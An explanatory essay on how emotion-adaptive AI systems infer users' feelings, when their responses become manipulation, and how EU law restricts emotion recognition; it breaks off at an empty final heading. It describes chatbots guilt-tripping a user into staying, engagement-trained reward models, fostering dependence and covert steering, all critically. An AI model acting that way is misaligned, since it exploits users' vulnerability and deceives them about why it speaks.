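# Standards against manipulation in AI systems that adapt to users' emotions

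## How AI systems read and respond to a user's emotions

An emotion-adaptive system is an AI system that changes what it says, how it says it or when it says it according to an estimate of the user's emotional state. Estimating that state from text, voice, face, body signals or behaviour is called emotion inference. Researchers call the field "emotional AI" or "affective computing". *Feeling Machines* (Chavan, Cenaj and colleagues, 2025) lists companionship, therapy, education and customer service among its uses. General-purpose chatbots also belong on that list.

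People disagree about what rules should govern these systems. Some would ban emotion inference itself. Others would allow it with notice and consent, or would require the provider to act in the user's interests, and still others would regulate very little. Each position depends on assumptions about how the systems work, such as that emotion inference is a separate step that could be switched off, or that a user could tell when it is happening.

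### A message at bedtime

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they had an awful day and are going to bed. The system has three candidate replies. Reply A is neutral: "Okay. Good night." Reply B is warm and lets the user go: "I'm sorry it was such a rough day. Sleep well." Reply C asks them to stay: "Already? I'll be lonely without you. Can't we talk a bit longer?"

All three are fluent and on topic. B and C also share the interpretation that the user feels low and might welcome some company.

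### The loop

To get from the message to one of those replies, and to learn from what happens next, the system goes through a cycle:

1. It collects signals. Here they are the words, the hour and perhaps the fact that this user normally chats until one in the morning.
2. It infers a state, with some uncertainty. The message probably comes from a tired person at the end of a bad day, but it could come from someone in real distress. A careful system keeps both possibilities open and puts a probability on each. (How accurate such estimates are is a dispute of its own.)
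3. It chooses a response. That may mean picking words, a tone of voice, or a moment to send a notification.
4. It observes the reaction. The user logs off, or stays, or writes back sounding different.
5. It updates. Within the conversation it revises the estimate. Over months, the provider may also retrain the system on thousands of such reactions.

Parks, Atluru and colleagues (2025), in *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI*, divide the work of reading and responding to emotions into four abilities: sensing an emotional cue, explaining it in context, responding, and adapting over time. They do not assume that the machine feels anything. Many of the skills they care about, such as recovering after a misjudged remark, only appear over several turns, so a test that scores a single reply will miss them.

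Rosenberg (2026), in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, compares this cycle to a thermostat, a control system that reads the temperature of a house, turns the heater on or off, and reads again. Similarly, the AI system tries to influence the user, detects the reaction, adjusts its tactics and repeats. Rosenberg writes as a critic and assumes from the start that the loop serves a paying sponsor's objective, which makes it manipulative by design. But the same loop would work just as well if its goal were a calmer, better-rested user, just as a thermostat can be set to a different temperature.

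### What the system can read

Word choice in typed text reveals a user's mood, and so can a pattern across several messages. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes on earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can draw on in a later, separate conversation. A specially trained model writes the notes, which cover the acute risks of suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. A note from last week about self-harm would change how the bedtime message reads.

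Voice adds pitch, pace and hesitation to the cues a system can use to read emotion. Wu and Ding (2026) say in *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* that Google's voice model picks up pitch and pace better than its predecessor and adjusts more readily when a caller sounds frustrated or confused.

Cameras and wearables can also pick up physical signs of emotion. For augmented-reality headsets, Rosenberg lists facial expression, eye movement, pupil size, breathing, heart rate and skin conductance. Some of this is a forecast about what advertisers might do with such devices, though many headsets already track faces, eyes and posture. In *The workplace learns to feel*, an article IBM published, Brodsky reports on a virtual assistant from a Purdue University laboratory that watches office meetings for slumped posture and drifting eye contact, and may suggest a slower pace when people stop paying attention.

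AI systems can also infer emotions from usage patterns, such as how long a session lasts, when a user returns, and how often they ask for a different answer. Every provider already has this data, but it is ambiguous, since a three-hour session at night may reflect loneliness or a deadline. ChatGPT's break reminders, which OpenAI introduced in August 2025, appear during long sessions, so they don't require the system to infer how the user feels.

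### Why a language model needs no emotion detector

Some tools that work from cameras and sensors use one component to label the user's emotion, such as "sad", and a second to write a reply based on that label. A large language model can respond to emotion without these separate components. It first learns to predict text that people wrote, and an angry customer's next sentence differs from a contented one's, so a model that tracks emotion predicts better.

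Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for internal representations of emotion in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from their employer, Anthropic. They had the model write short stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, recorded its internal activity as it processed the stories, and extracted a characteristic pattern for each emotion, called an "emotion vector". In one test of what activated these patterns, a cheerful user says their pain has gone after taking the painkiller Tylenol and asks for more. The researchers changed only the dose, so spotting emotional keywords would not produce a difference. The "terrified" pattern was stronger at 8,000 milligrams, a dangerous amount, than at 1,000, although the user still reported feeling great.

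In a further test relevant to the bedtime message, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight prompts that called for a reply with a different emotional tone from the user's, such as one from a nervous user who needs a calm answer. They compared the model's activity at the end of the user's message with its activity just before the reply began. The two were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.11), which suggests that the model was not simply echoing the user's mood. Activity just before the reply predicted the reply's tone closely, with a correlation of 0.87, against 0.59 for activity at the end of the user's message. The exact figures are tentative because they come from only eight prompts and one model. The evidence that the emotion patterns affect replies is stronger, because the team also amplified the patterns artificially and the model's text shifted to match. Anthropic's summary of the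 research, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, gives an example much like ours, in which a user writes that everything is terrible and the "loving" pattern becomes active before and during a sympathetic reply.

Tests that examine only a model's outputs give weaker evidence. *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly* (Bardol, 2025) put 52 questions to GPT-4 in neutral, positive and negative wordings and reported that negative wordings rarely drew negative answers. But GPT-4 graded its own answers, and the paper's text and tables disagree on the counts. Many of the negative versions were also sceptical leading questions, so it is hard to tell whether the model was responding to the user's mood or to their opinion.

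A language model's estimate of a user's emotions may exist only as a pattern of numbers that nobody wrote down and no user sees. This may leave no separate feature to switch off, as Google's voice products suggest. Google Cloud's *Configure Gemini capabilities* says that developers using an older model, Gemini 2.5, had to turn on a setting called "Affective Dialog" before the model would respond to a speaker's tone of voice. The newer gemini-3.8-live does not require the setting.

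The style of the reply, by contrast, is easy to change. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) gave language models a one-line standing instruction, "You are very emotional", and replies that had been mostly neutral and professional became sympathetic or sorrowful, often to excess. A developer who wanted more replies like reply C could start by adding a similar instruction.

### One estimate, two goals

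What decides between B and C is the score the system tries to maximise. Write x for the signals, s for a possible state of the user and a for a candidate reply. The expected score of a reply is then

score(a) = Σₛ P(s | x) × V(a, s)

The system scores each possible reply a. For each state the user might be in, it multiplies the probability P of that state given the signals by the value V of sending a to a user in that state, then adds up the results. It sends the reply with the highest total. P comes from emotion inference, and the provider's goal determines V.

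In an invented example, the system estimates an 80% chance that the user is merely tired and a 20% chance that they are in distress. We first define V as the further minutes the user will spend in the app, and then as the user's welfare on a scale from −10 to 10.

| Reply | Minutes if tired | Minutes if distressed | Expected minutes | Welfare if tired | Welfare if distressed | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
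| A (neutral) | 1 | 2 | 1.2 | 1 | −2 | 0.4 |
| B (warm, lets go) | 1 | 6 | 2.0 | 4 | 3 | 3.8 |
| C (asks to stay) | 10 | 25 | 13.0 | −4 | −6 | −4.4 |

C scores by far the highest for time but the lowest for welfare, where B scores highest. Both calculations use the same probabilities. A better estimate of the user's distress would not help the user, because if the system became certain of distress, C's lead over B on time would grow from 11 minutes to 19. The table's figures for how long pleas like C hold people are assumptions that experiments would need to test.

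*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes a real case of the time-spent version in Chai, an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. The chatbot drafted several candidate replies. A second model, the reward model, estimated the probability that each one was "engaging" given the conversation so far, and the app sent the reply with the highest score. In the simplest version of the method, the reward model's training data counted a reply as engaging if the user wrote anything back. Under that rule, reply B to the bedtime message would count as a failure if it worked and the user went to sleep, while C would count as a success if it drew even a reluctant "okay, five minutes". The method can therefore favor C without any label for emotion or rule about loneliness.

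Adding the reward model made conversations up to 70% longer and raised user retention by more than 30% in live tests against the same chatbot without it. The chatbot was small and primitive by today's standards. These two measures also don't show whether its replies became more entertaining or more clingy.

Formal models likewise treat the goal as replaceable. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models an algorithm that maximises engagement over a session, and notes that any other measure of utility, including human approval, could replace engagement. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (2026), which deals with advertising inside AI answers, first scores each choice by the operator's revenue. It then adds the user's benefit to the score without changing how it models the user's behaviour.

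Although the swap is trivial on paper, welfare is harder to measure than minutes. The next morning, the user may be glad they slept or regret that they didn't, and the provider will usually never find out. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which calls for AI companies to offer an optional mode built around long-term well-being, proposes measuring delayed outcomes such as regret and progress towards the user's goals. It concedes that these signals are sparse and noisy, and that training tends to drift towards whatever signal is plentiful. A welfare score also has to specify whose welfare it counts, over what period and by which values, as *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues, and the table's single column of welfare figures specifies none of these.

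A company's stated goals can combine the two. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company cares less about time spent than about whether users got what they came for. It also says the company tracks whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful. That sign is ambiguous, because a user who slept well after reply B and one who felt guilty after reply C might both come back the next day.

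### The same loop in other products

General assistants respond to users' emotions with caution as well as warmth. ChatGPT is meant to calm the situation, withhold dangerous details or point towards help when its estimate of risk rises. OpenAI reports that its 2026 changes improved safe responses by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm.

Tutoring systems more often look for frustration or boredom. Google Cloud's *Gemini Live API overview* lists "learner companions" among the uses of a voice system that matches its tone to the speaker's. A tutor that detects frustration could offer a hint. It could also give the answer, which would please the student more but teach them less.

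Customer service systems use similar estimates. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) describes a voice model that can speak calmly while resolving a problem, sympathetically to a frustrated caller, and cheerfully after a success. A company could use the model's estimate of a caller's frustration to speed up a refund, or to decide how hard to resist giving one.

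Advertising brings in a third party with its own goal. Parks and colleagues, whose work Inflection AI funded, describe a chatbot that collects data on users' mental states and sells it to advertisers without their knowledge, or that steers unhappy users towards products marketed as comfort items. Rosenberg imagines a car shopper wearing AI glasses in a coffeehouse. The glasses add a simulated couple at the next table, talking about how much they like their new car. The couple talk more about performance after a remark about the engine catches the wearer's attention, and stop discussing the sound system when that attention fades. The wearer never speaks to them and believes they are real customers.

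## What separates manipulation from emotional support

Replies B and C in the bedtime example both respond to the user's low mood and could change how the user feels, but most people would call B supportive and C manipulative. Manipulation is, roughly, influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement. Philosophers usually contrast it with rational persuasion, which offers reasons, and with coercion, which leaves no acceptable alternative. They disagree about exactly what distinguishes it, so a rule against manipulation could forbid C under one definition and allow it under another.

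A definition of manipulation should include only some of the influences, short of coercion, that don't work by argument. A definition that included all of them would count B as manipulation, because B contains no argument. It would also include graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out.

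### Hidden influence

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decisions. Influence is hidden when the target is unaware of it or when it defeats assumptions that people can normally rely on. Smokers may not know the psychology behind a graphic health warning, for example, but its influence isn't hidden, because they rightly assume that health officials want them to quit. It would be hidden if the alcohol lobby had secretly paid for the warnings to turn smokers into drinkers. Under this definition, someone must also intend to hide the influence.

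Susser and colleagues give the example of a person who loves martinis but ought not to drink. In one version, friends parade martinis in front of the person, who gives in. The friends have behaved badly, but the person knew what they were doing and could weigh it. In another version, friends who want the person to stay sober quietly post articles about alcohol and weight gain where the person will see them. The plan works, and the person agrees that drinking less is better. Susser and colleagues count only the second case as manipulation.

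Replies A and B pass this test easily, since anyone can see why a chatbot might say something kind after a bad day. C is harder to judge because it openly asks the user to stay and openly appeals to guilt. Susser and colleagues argue that an obvious guilt trip isn't manipulation. They call it coercion if the target can't resist, and persuasion by bad reasons if the target could resist but gives in. C therefore counts as manipulation only because it hides why the system chose it. A user may take "I'll be lonely" as a report of a feeling, when the system picked the sentence because it keeps people in the app.

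Suppose the app announces that it uses guilt to keep people talking, and then sends C. On the hidden-influence account, sending C is then no longer manipulative. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, finds this implausible. He borrows a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, in which a father keeps telling his daughter Janice that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. Janice can recognize the tactic and still feel guilty and cancel the trip.

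Klenk also objects that if manipulation must be hidden, whether a tactic counts as manipulation depends on the victim. A car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride would stop being manipulative the moment the buyer saw through him. Governments might then conclude that they should teach the public to spot tricks and leave the companies alone. Susser and colleagues partly answer this by judging a practice on whether a reasonable person would expect it to manipulate, even if it sometimes fails. This covers the salesman whose buyer sees through him, but not a guilt trip that the manipulator announces. Hiddenness seems more useful as a warning sign than as a definition. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) similarly treats covertness as a good but sometimes misleading proxy for manipulation.

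### Feelings that fit the situation

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) describes a manipulator as adjusting someone's "psychological levers" of belief, desire and emotion. Each lever has an ideal setting, and acting manipulatively means trying to move a lever away from it. Beliefs should be true and relevant to the decision at hand. Desires should match what the person thinks they have most reason to do. Emotions should suit the facts and draw attention to whatever matters most.

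An emotional response can be rational. Fear makes people pay attention to an approaching tornado, and someone who felt none would be worse at deciding what to do. Noggle gives the example of a speaker who describes starving children vividly so that a listener will give their suffering its proper weight. The description moves the listener closer to a sound judgement by making them sad. The same technique becomes manipulative when the speaker wants the listener to give something more weight than it deserves.

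On this account B is support, because sympathy suits a rough day and the reply doesn't interfere with the user's plan to sleep. C resembles Noggle's story of Hansel and Gretel, who take turns choosing where to eat. It is Gretel's turn, but Hansel sulks until she gives in. He doesn't need to lie or hide anything, because he wants her sympathy to give his preference more weight than it deserves. C uses the system's supposed loneliness the same way. Announcing the tactic would not excuse it, since Noggle notes that people can know someone is playing on their emotions and still give in.

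The weak point in Noggle's account of manipulation is who sets the standard. Noggle uses the influencer's own view of what is ideal, just as whether a statement is a lie depends on whether the speaker believes it. By this standard, a child who sulks in the sincere belief that they deserve more attention is not manipulating anyone. The same is true of a product manager who instructs a chatbot to keep lonely people chatting late into the night, sincerely believing they are better off for it. Some philosophers prefer an objective standard, which would count the product manager's conduct as manipulation. But someone would then have to decide how much guilt is appropriate when a chatbot asks a user to stay, and Noggle concedes that reasonable people often disagree about such things.

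A comforting half-truth is a harder case for this account. Suppose a user gave a poor presentation and asks whether their boss will hold it against them. The system estimates that the boss probably will, but replies that bosses forget these things all the time. The user relaxes and sleeps. By Noggle's standard this is manipulation, because the system's makers have set it up to leave the user with a belief that the evidence doesn't support, though sparing the user a sleepless night may excuse it. *Is Deception in Emulated Empathy Innately Bad?* (Bakir and McStay, 2024) concludes that deception in systems that imitate understanding and responding to feelings can be acceptable in some circumstances, but not where it violates trust, loyalty or a duty to act in the user's interests. One soothing exaggeration might stay within those limits, but repeating it every night for a month could leave the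 user badly misinformed about their job.

### Carelessness about reasons

Klenk focuses on why someone chose a message rather than on the message itself. In his view, someone acts manipulatively if they use a method to get a person to do, think or feel something and don't care whether it shows the person any reasons they have for going along. He applies this to reminders from the meditation app Headspace. The reminders are manipulative if the designers chose them to increase use without caring whether they show users a reason to meditate, but not if the designers chose them because they show users such a reason.

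So nobody can judge the bedtime replies from their wording. Chai's reward model, which picked whichever reply seemed most engaging, would be careless in Klenk's sense whatever it picked. Even "Okay. Good night." could count as manipulation if the system sent it because curt replies happened to bring users back. Replacing minutes with welfare in the scoring formula would not fix this. A welfare-maximising system might send B because it works, regardless of whether it helps the user see why rest is a good idea. Klenk says much the same of officials who steer people towards healthier choices. They care whether people have reasons to choose well, but not whether the steering reveals those reasons.

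Klenk's definition of manipulation seems far too broad, since it covers most advertising and a good deal of parenting. He accepts this breadth because he doesn't think manipulation is always wrong. A regulator who adopted his definition would need a second test to decide which cases to forbid.

Klenk's account does have an advantage with machines, which may manipulate without intending to. If manipulation requires intent, then nobody manipulates the user when an engagement-trained system learns to send C without anyone having planned it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several ways to avoid this conclusion. One is to drop intent from the definition, another is to say that machines manipulate only in a looser sense, and a third is to look for a lack of care in how the system operates or how its designers built it. The third fits the bedtime case well. A company that rewards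 its system for any response from the user, and never checks what kinds of message earn the reward, has been careless even if it never wanted guilt trips.

In 2021, Klenk went further and suggested that machines may be unable to influence people in any other way, since most of them can't grasp cause and effect. A current language model can explain why sleep helps after a bad day, but that doesn't show that it chooses a reply because of that reason.

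### Exploiting a weakness

Emotion-adaptive systems raise a more specific concern because they can detect when a person is easiest to sway. In 1978, the philosopher Joel Rudinow defined manipulation as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), a shorter article by Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, also includes the exploitation of vulnerabilities in its definition. Their longer article treats such exploitation as the usual way hidden influence works, and says that manipulation grows more worrying the more closely it targets an individual.

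The clearest case Susser and colleagues discuss is a Facebook strategy document that an Australian newspaper obtained in 2017. According to the newspaper, it described how the company could work out when teenagers felt "stressed", "defeated" or "useless", and how advertisers could reach them at those times. Facebook replied that the report was misleading and that the tools were not for targeting advertisements. Susser and colleagues also discuss the ride-hailing company Uber, whose app showed drivers messages when they tried to log off, such as one telling them they were $10 short of earning $330. The message exploited people's preoccupation with goals, even though the target was arbitrary, and like C, it arrived just as someone was trying to leave.

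A system can detect a weakness without exploiting it. Replies B and C both rely on the estimate that the user feels low, and B would be worse without it. One test for exploitation is whether the influence works better the worse the person feels. C's does, on the invented figures for the bedtime example. But a good crisis line also does the most for people in distress, so we also need to ask whether the influence relieves the weakness or uses it for something else.

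### Four dimensions for AI systems

The philosophical accounts mostly concern human manipulators. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviews the literature as it applies to AI and sorts it along four dimensions, each with its own measurement problems.

A system has an incentive to influence a user's state of mind if doing so raises the score it receives in training. For example, if training rewards time spent in the app, and users stay longer when a reply makes them feel guilty, the system has an incentive to make them feel guilty. It may still fail to act on this incentive, for instance because it has had too little training. It could also produce a guilt-tripping reply with no incentive at all, by imitating guilt trips in the human writing it learned from.

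Carroll and colleagues say a system has **intent** when its behaviour makes sense as the product of reasoning or planning about how to reach an objective. They don't imply that the system is conscious. One approach they discuss is to change the effects of an action and see whether the system adapts. Suppose guilt stopped keeping users in the app. If the system switched to flattery, that would suggest it had been using guilt to keep them there. If it went on using guilt, the behaviour probably had another cause. Intent also matters in law. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* notes that the Act's prohibition concerns techniques that are "purposefully" manipulative.

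**Covertness** is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires some of it. They classify influence that people notice as persuasion if they agree to it and coercion if they don't. By that definition, an announced guilt trip would be coercion, which seems too strong a term for a message the user can close. Covertness is also hard to measure, because users may misunderstand the system, and asking whether it influenced them can prompt them to say yes.

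**Harm.** On one definition, an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Applying this definition requires a baseline for comparison. The user loses more sleep with reply C than with reply A, but C might still leave them better off than an evening with no chatbot and nobody to talk to. Choosing a baseline involves a judgement about what the user's life should be like without the system, and people will disagree about that.

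Carroll and colleagues don't combine the four into a definition. They think a system might learn to manipulate people without its designers intending it, but they still hold designers responsible for making systems safe.

### Where the verdicts differ

| Account | A (neutral) | B (warm, lets go) | C (asks to stay) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Not manipulation | Not manipulation, unless the warmth has a concealed purpose | Manipulation only if it conceals something, such as why the system is asking |
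| Feelings that don't fit | Not manipulation | Not manipulation | Manipulation, if those behind it think the guilt is out of place |
| Carelessness about reasons | Depends on why the system chose it | Depends on why the system chose it | Manipulation, if the system chose it to gain minutes |
| Exploiting a weakness | Not manipulation | Not manipulation | Manipulation, if it uses the user's low mood to keep them there |

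C can count as manipulation on all four accounts, but a regulator would need to know different things depending on the account, such as what the user understood, what the developers believed, how the system selects its replies, or how it treats people who are struggling. Only on Klenk's account would a system trained for engagement be manipulative if it happened to send B, even though the message was kind and the user went to bed.

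### Why benefit does not settle the matter

A system can manipulate a user and still leave them better off. For example, a system that is scored on how much its user sleeps might make its replies slower and duller after midnight, without telling the user, until the user gives up and goes to bed. The user never asked for this, but feels better in the morning and might well be grateful.

Susser and colleagues' standard would class this as manipulation, like the articles that the friends posted about alcohol. Klenk would agree, because the dull replies give the user no reason to sleep. If the system's makers sincerely think that sleep is best for the user, Noggle might call it "non-rational counselling", his term for steering someone by means other than argument towards what the influencer believes is ideal for that person. It would have been better for the system to write, "It's one o'clock,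 and you said you have an early start," which serves the same goal and gives the user a reason that they could accept or reject.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a more serious version, in which Tonya has left an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, and her friend Irving manipulates her into staying away. Irving may have done the right thing overall, but it still seems that helping her honestly would have been better. That is hard to explain if manipulation is wrong only because of the damage it does. Many philosophers think it is also wrong because the person loses control over their own decisions, or because they are treated as a device to operate.

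Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, build this distinction into PUPPET, a taxonomy of manipulation by chatbots. The first stage is to decide whether an influence is manipulation, based on how hidden it is, whether it exploits vulnerabilities, and how far it targets the individual. No single feature has to be present. The second stage is to decide whether the manipulation is wrong, based on who benefits, how vulnerable the user is, whether the user can reverse the result, and how much power each side has.

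Shen and colleagues give the example of a user who says they feel alone and have nobody to talk to. A chatbot with a hidden aim of increasing dependence might present itself as the only place to turn, and mention that it knows the user is introverted. A chatbot with a better aim would offer support that leaves the user free to look elsewhere. The two stages are useful because they let a reviewer call a tactic a trick even when it is well meant. However, the first stage relies heavily on covertness. Shen and colleagues attribute that emphasis partly to Noggle, but Noggle's 1996 paper rejects covertness as the test. A guilt trip that is openly announced remains an awkward case for their approach.

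### Questions for a usable standard

Manipulation may have no definition that covers every case. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen, whose 2025 book the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, argues that manipulation has no sharp boundary and that cases resemble the clearest examples to varying degrees. Barnhill suggests that people doing applied work can often skip the definition and ask which feature of an influence prompts the complaint. For AI systems that adapt to users' emotions, four features account for most of the complaints.

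**Whose goal does the influence serve?** This depends mainly on what the provider rewards during training and measures afterwards. Reply C serves a target for time spent, whatever it says about loneliness. Companies and users often share goals, since a company also profits when satisfied users return. It is therefore easier to tell whose goal a reply serves when the two conflict, such as at bedtime, when the user wants to sleep and the company wants the conversation to continue.

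**Would the user endorse the influence if someone explained it?** A user who had asked for help getting to bed might be happy with the dull replies, while another would be furious. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people in advance how they want a system to influence them, such as how much time they want to spend on a platform next month, and asking afterwards whether they approve of the change. Answers given in advance deserve more trust, because a system that changes people may also change what they approve of. Explaining an influence can also weaken it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people talked with a manipulative chatbot. Those who saw its tactics and hidden aims labelled during the conversation shifted their beliefs towards its objective 78% less than those who did not.

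One test is whether the system exploits a weakness it has detected in the user. A reviewer could compare its replies to the same message from distressed and contented users. It would be reassuring if the distressed users received gentler replies, but not if they received more pleas to stay.

**Is leaving easy?** Asking this identifies open guilt trips, which the hidden-influence account misses. Some philosophers regard manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion, as when a doctor makes clear that they will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient can still refuse, but refusing has become awkward. C makes leaving awkward in the same way for a user who only wanted to say good night, and a second plea after the user has declined the first would make leaving even harder.

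## The case against inferring emotions

Some critics object to AI systems estimating users' moods at all, since a company can't misuse an estimate it doesn't have. People who judge a system by whose goal its replies serve, or by how easily users can leave, have already accepted that it may make these estimates.

In 2021, when the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, was still a proposal, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) said in a joint opinion that it should prohibit using AI to infer a person's emotions, which they called "highly undesirable" (EDPB and EDPS, 2021). The EDPB brings together national data protection authorities, and the EDPS oversees the EU's own institutions. Both bodies accepted exceptions for health and research, with safeguards and limits on using the data for other purposes.

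Digital rights groups want similar restrictions. Amnesty International (2025) asked the Dutch authorities to ban emotion recognition wherever it puts human rights at stake. Marda and Jakubowska, who work for the rights groups ARTICLE 19 and European Digital Rights (EDRi), called for an end to Europe's market in the technology, citing reports of its use to persecute Uyghurs in China. In an open letter about the AI Act, EDRi and other groups said the tools have "fundamental flaws in their scientific underpinnings" and are highly intrusive.

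Critics of inferring emotions argue that the estimates are unreliable, that they intrude on people's inner lives, and that employers and schools can use them against people who can't easily refuse. The first argument, if correct, weakens the second, because estimates that are mostly noise reveal little about anyone's inner life. But a manager who believes those estimates can still do damage.

### Whether the estimates can be trusted

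Many early tools read faces, on the assumption that anger, sadness and other emotions each have a typical expression. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues reviewed the evidence for that assumption and found it weak. An angry person may scowl, but may also cry or smile, and a person who scowls may just be concentrating. Findings from one culture or situation may not hold in another.

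The review influenced the legal debate. A footnote in the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* refers to it, and the Act's explanatory text lists the same shortcomings: "limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability". The review carries less weight against chatbots, however, because it was about faces, and chatbot users can say in words how they feel.

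In a 2025 study cited in *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?* (Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska, 2026), language models averaged 81% on tests of emotional understanding, against 56% for people. Those tests come with an answer key, but there is none for what a real caller feels. Krzemińska and colleagues, who work for the telecoms company Orange, therefore asked the more basic question of whether a model gives the same score when it rates the same moment of a conversation twice.

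They took 15 anonymised calls to a Polish call centre, 52 minutes in all, and divided them into 552 segments. Three models (GPT-4o audio, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash) received the recordings along with accurate transcripts. Each model scored the segments on about 200 measures of the caller and the conversation, four times over, with the same settings. The researchers then calculated an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) for each measure:

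ICC = (B − W) / (B + (k − 1) × W)

B is how much the scores vary between segments, W is how much they vary when the model scores the same segment again, and k is the number of runs, here four. A model that gives each segment the same score on every run gets an ICC of 1. If B is 10 and W is 1, the ICC is 9/13, or about 0.69, which the researchers class as moderate. If the system averages its four scores before using them, the formula becomes (B − W) / B, and the result rises to 0.90, which they class as excellent. A company can average the scores when it studies last month's calls, but this is less practical when a caller is waiting for an answer.

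Only 31 of 213 measures (14.6%) had excellent single-run reliability in all three models. Averaging repeated runs raised the number to 89. The measures closest to emotion, which Krzemińska and colleagues group as "affect alignment", had a mean single-run ICC of 0.78 in GPT-4o audio, 0.50 in Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.45 in Gemini 2.5 Flash, although Gemini 2.5 Flash was more consistent than 2.0 Flash on most groups of measures. Counting measures, such as utterance length, tended to be stable, while measures that required interpretation depended more on the model.

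This is good evidence against acting on a single emotion score from one of these models, but weaker evidence about emotion inference in general. Fifteen calls is a small sample, and all three models are now old. The coefficient also falls when callers sound alike, because B shrinks, so a low figure doesn't always mean that the model's scores were unstable. Most importantly, the study measured repeatability, not correctness, and a model that labelled every quiet caller as sad would be perfectly repeatable but often wrong.

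### Whether better accuracy would help

The Dutch Data Protection Authority (2025) called AI emotion recognition "dubious and risky". Its examples included customer service lines that analyse callers' voices, smartwatches that measure stress, and chatbots that respond more empathetically because they recognise emotions. According to MLex's *Using AI for emotion recognition is 'risky,' Dutch privacy regulator warns* (2025), the regulator wants strict rules rather than a halt. Better models could make the technology less dubious but might also make it riskier.

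Inferring emotions can harm people even when the inference is correct. An office tool that detected boredom perfectly would never mistake an attentive employee for a bored one, but employees could no longer keep their boredom in a meeting private. The AI Act's explanatory text mentions privacy, human dignity and freedom of thought among the rights at stake, and a correct reading threatens all of these at least as much as a mistaken one. Accuracy doesn't protect people from manipulation either. In the bedtime example, the guilt-tripping reply's lead in time spent grew when the system was certain that the user was distressed.

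Some of the harm comes from errors, particularly if they affect some groups more than others. Amnesty's letter cites a 2019 article by Lauren Rhue, *Emotion-reading tech fails the racial bias test*. More accurate systems might reduce that discrimination. The argument that the science is weak is a poor basis for a permanent ban, because each new model could undermine it.

The argument from intrusion is more durable, but its supporters have to explain why a machine shouldn't notice sadness in someone's voice when a friend can do so without violating their privacy. The best answer is that a friend doesn't usually keep a searchable record, observe millions of people at once or profit from what they notice. People may also behave differently when they know a system is analysing them. Krzemińska and colleagues describe earlier research in which users stopped responding spontaneously and adjusted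 how they communicated. If that is common, emotion inference leaves people less free to speak naturally and makes the system's data less reliable.

### Power at work and school

A person who dislikes a chatbot's attention to their mood can switch chatbots, but an employee would have to change jobs to escape a manager's emotion monitor. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* describes a 2022 Hungarian case in which this difference in power was central. Budapest Bank used AI to analyse emotion in the voices of employees and customers. The Hungarian data protection authority found that this breached several principles of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, and told the bank to stop analysing emotions. It said that the employees' interests needed separate consideration because of their subordinate position.

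Students are in a similar position because the institution that watches them also grades them. The American privacy organization EPIC (2024) raised the harms to both groups in comments to the Dutch authority, which was consulting on how to apply the AI Act's new ban.

That ban, in Article 5(1)(f), covers AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. It applies to companies that sell such systems and to those that use them. In its guidelines, the European Commission interprets "workplace" to include home offices, job interviews and volunteer work. A call centre may not track its employees' anger through their voices, but it may track its customers' anger, for example to help staff cope with difficult calls. A school may not use emotion recognition to gauge students' attention. A language-learning app may use it with people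 studying on their own, but not with students whose school requires the app.

The office assistant from Purdue that looks for slumped posture and drifting eye contact would probably be illegal in a European company if it inferred boredom from those signs. Employees may still practise with an emotion recognition tool as part of training if the results never reach human resources and can't affect their assessment or promotion.

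The exceptions for medical and safety uses are narrow. A medical use must involve a certified medical device. Safety means protecting life and health, so an employer can't use that exception to prevent theft. Tools that help autistic employees understand their colleagues' emotions qualify, but tools that look for burnout or depression among staff don't. The Commission doesn't accept general monitoring of well-being or stress as a medical or safety purpose.

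Other boundaries are less clear. Fatigue and pain count as physical states rather than emotions, so a system may warn a driver who is falling asleep. A system may also record that someone smiled, as long as it doesn't conclude that they are happy. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that tired people can look sad, that the law doesn't specify whether a mood is an emotion, and that it is unclear whether the ban covers a product, such as a meeting transcriber, that infers emotions only as a secondary function.

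### Why typed words fall outside the ban

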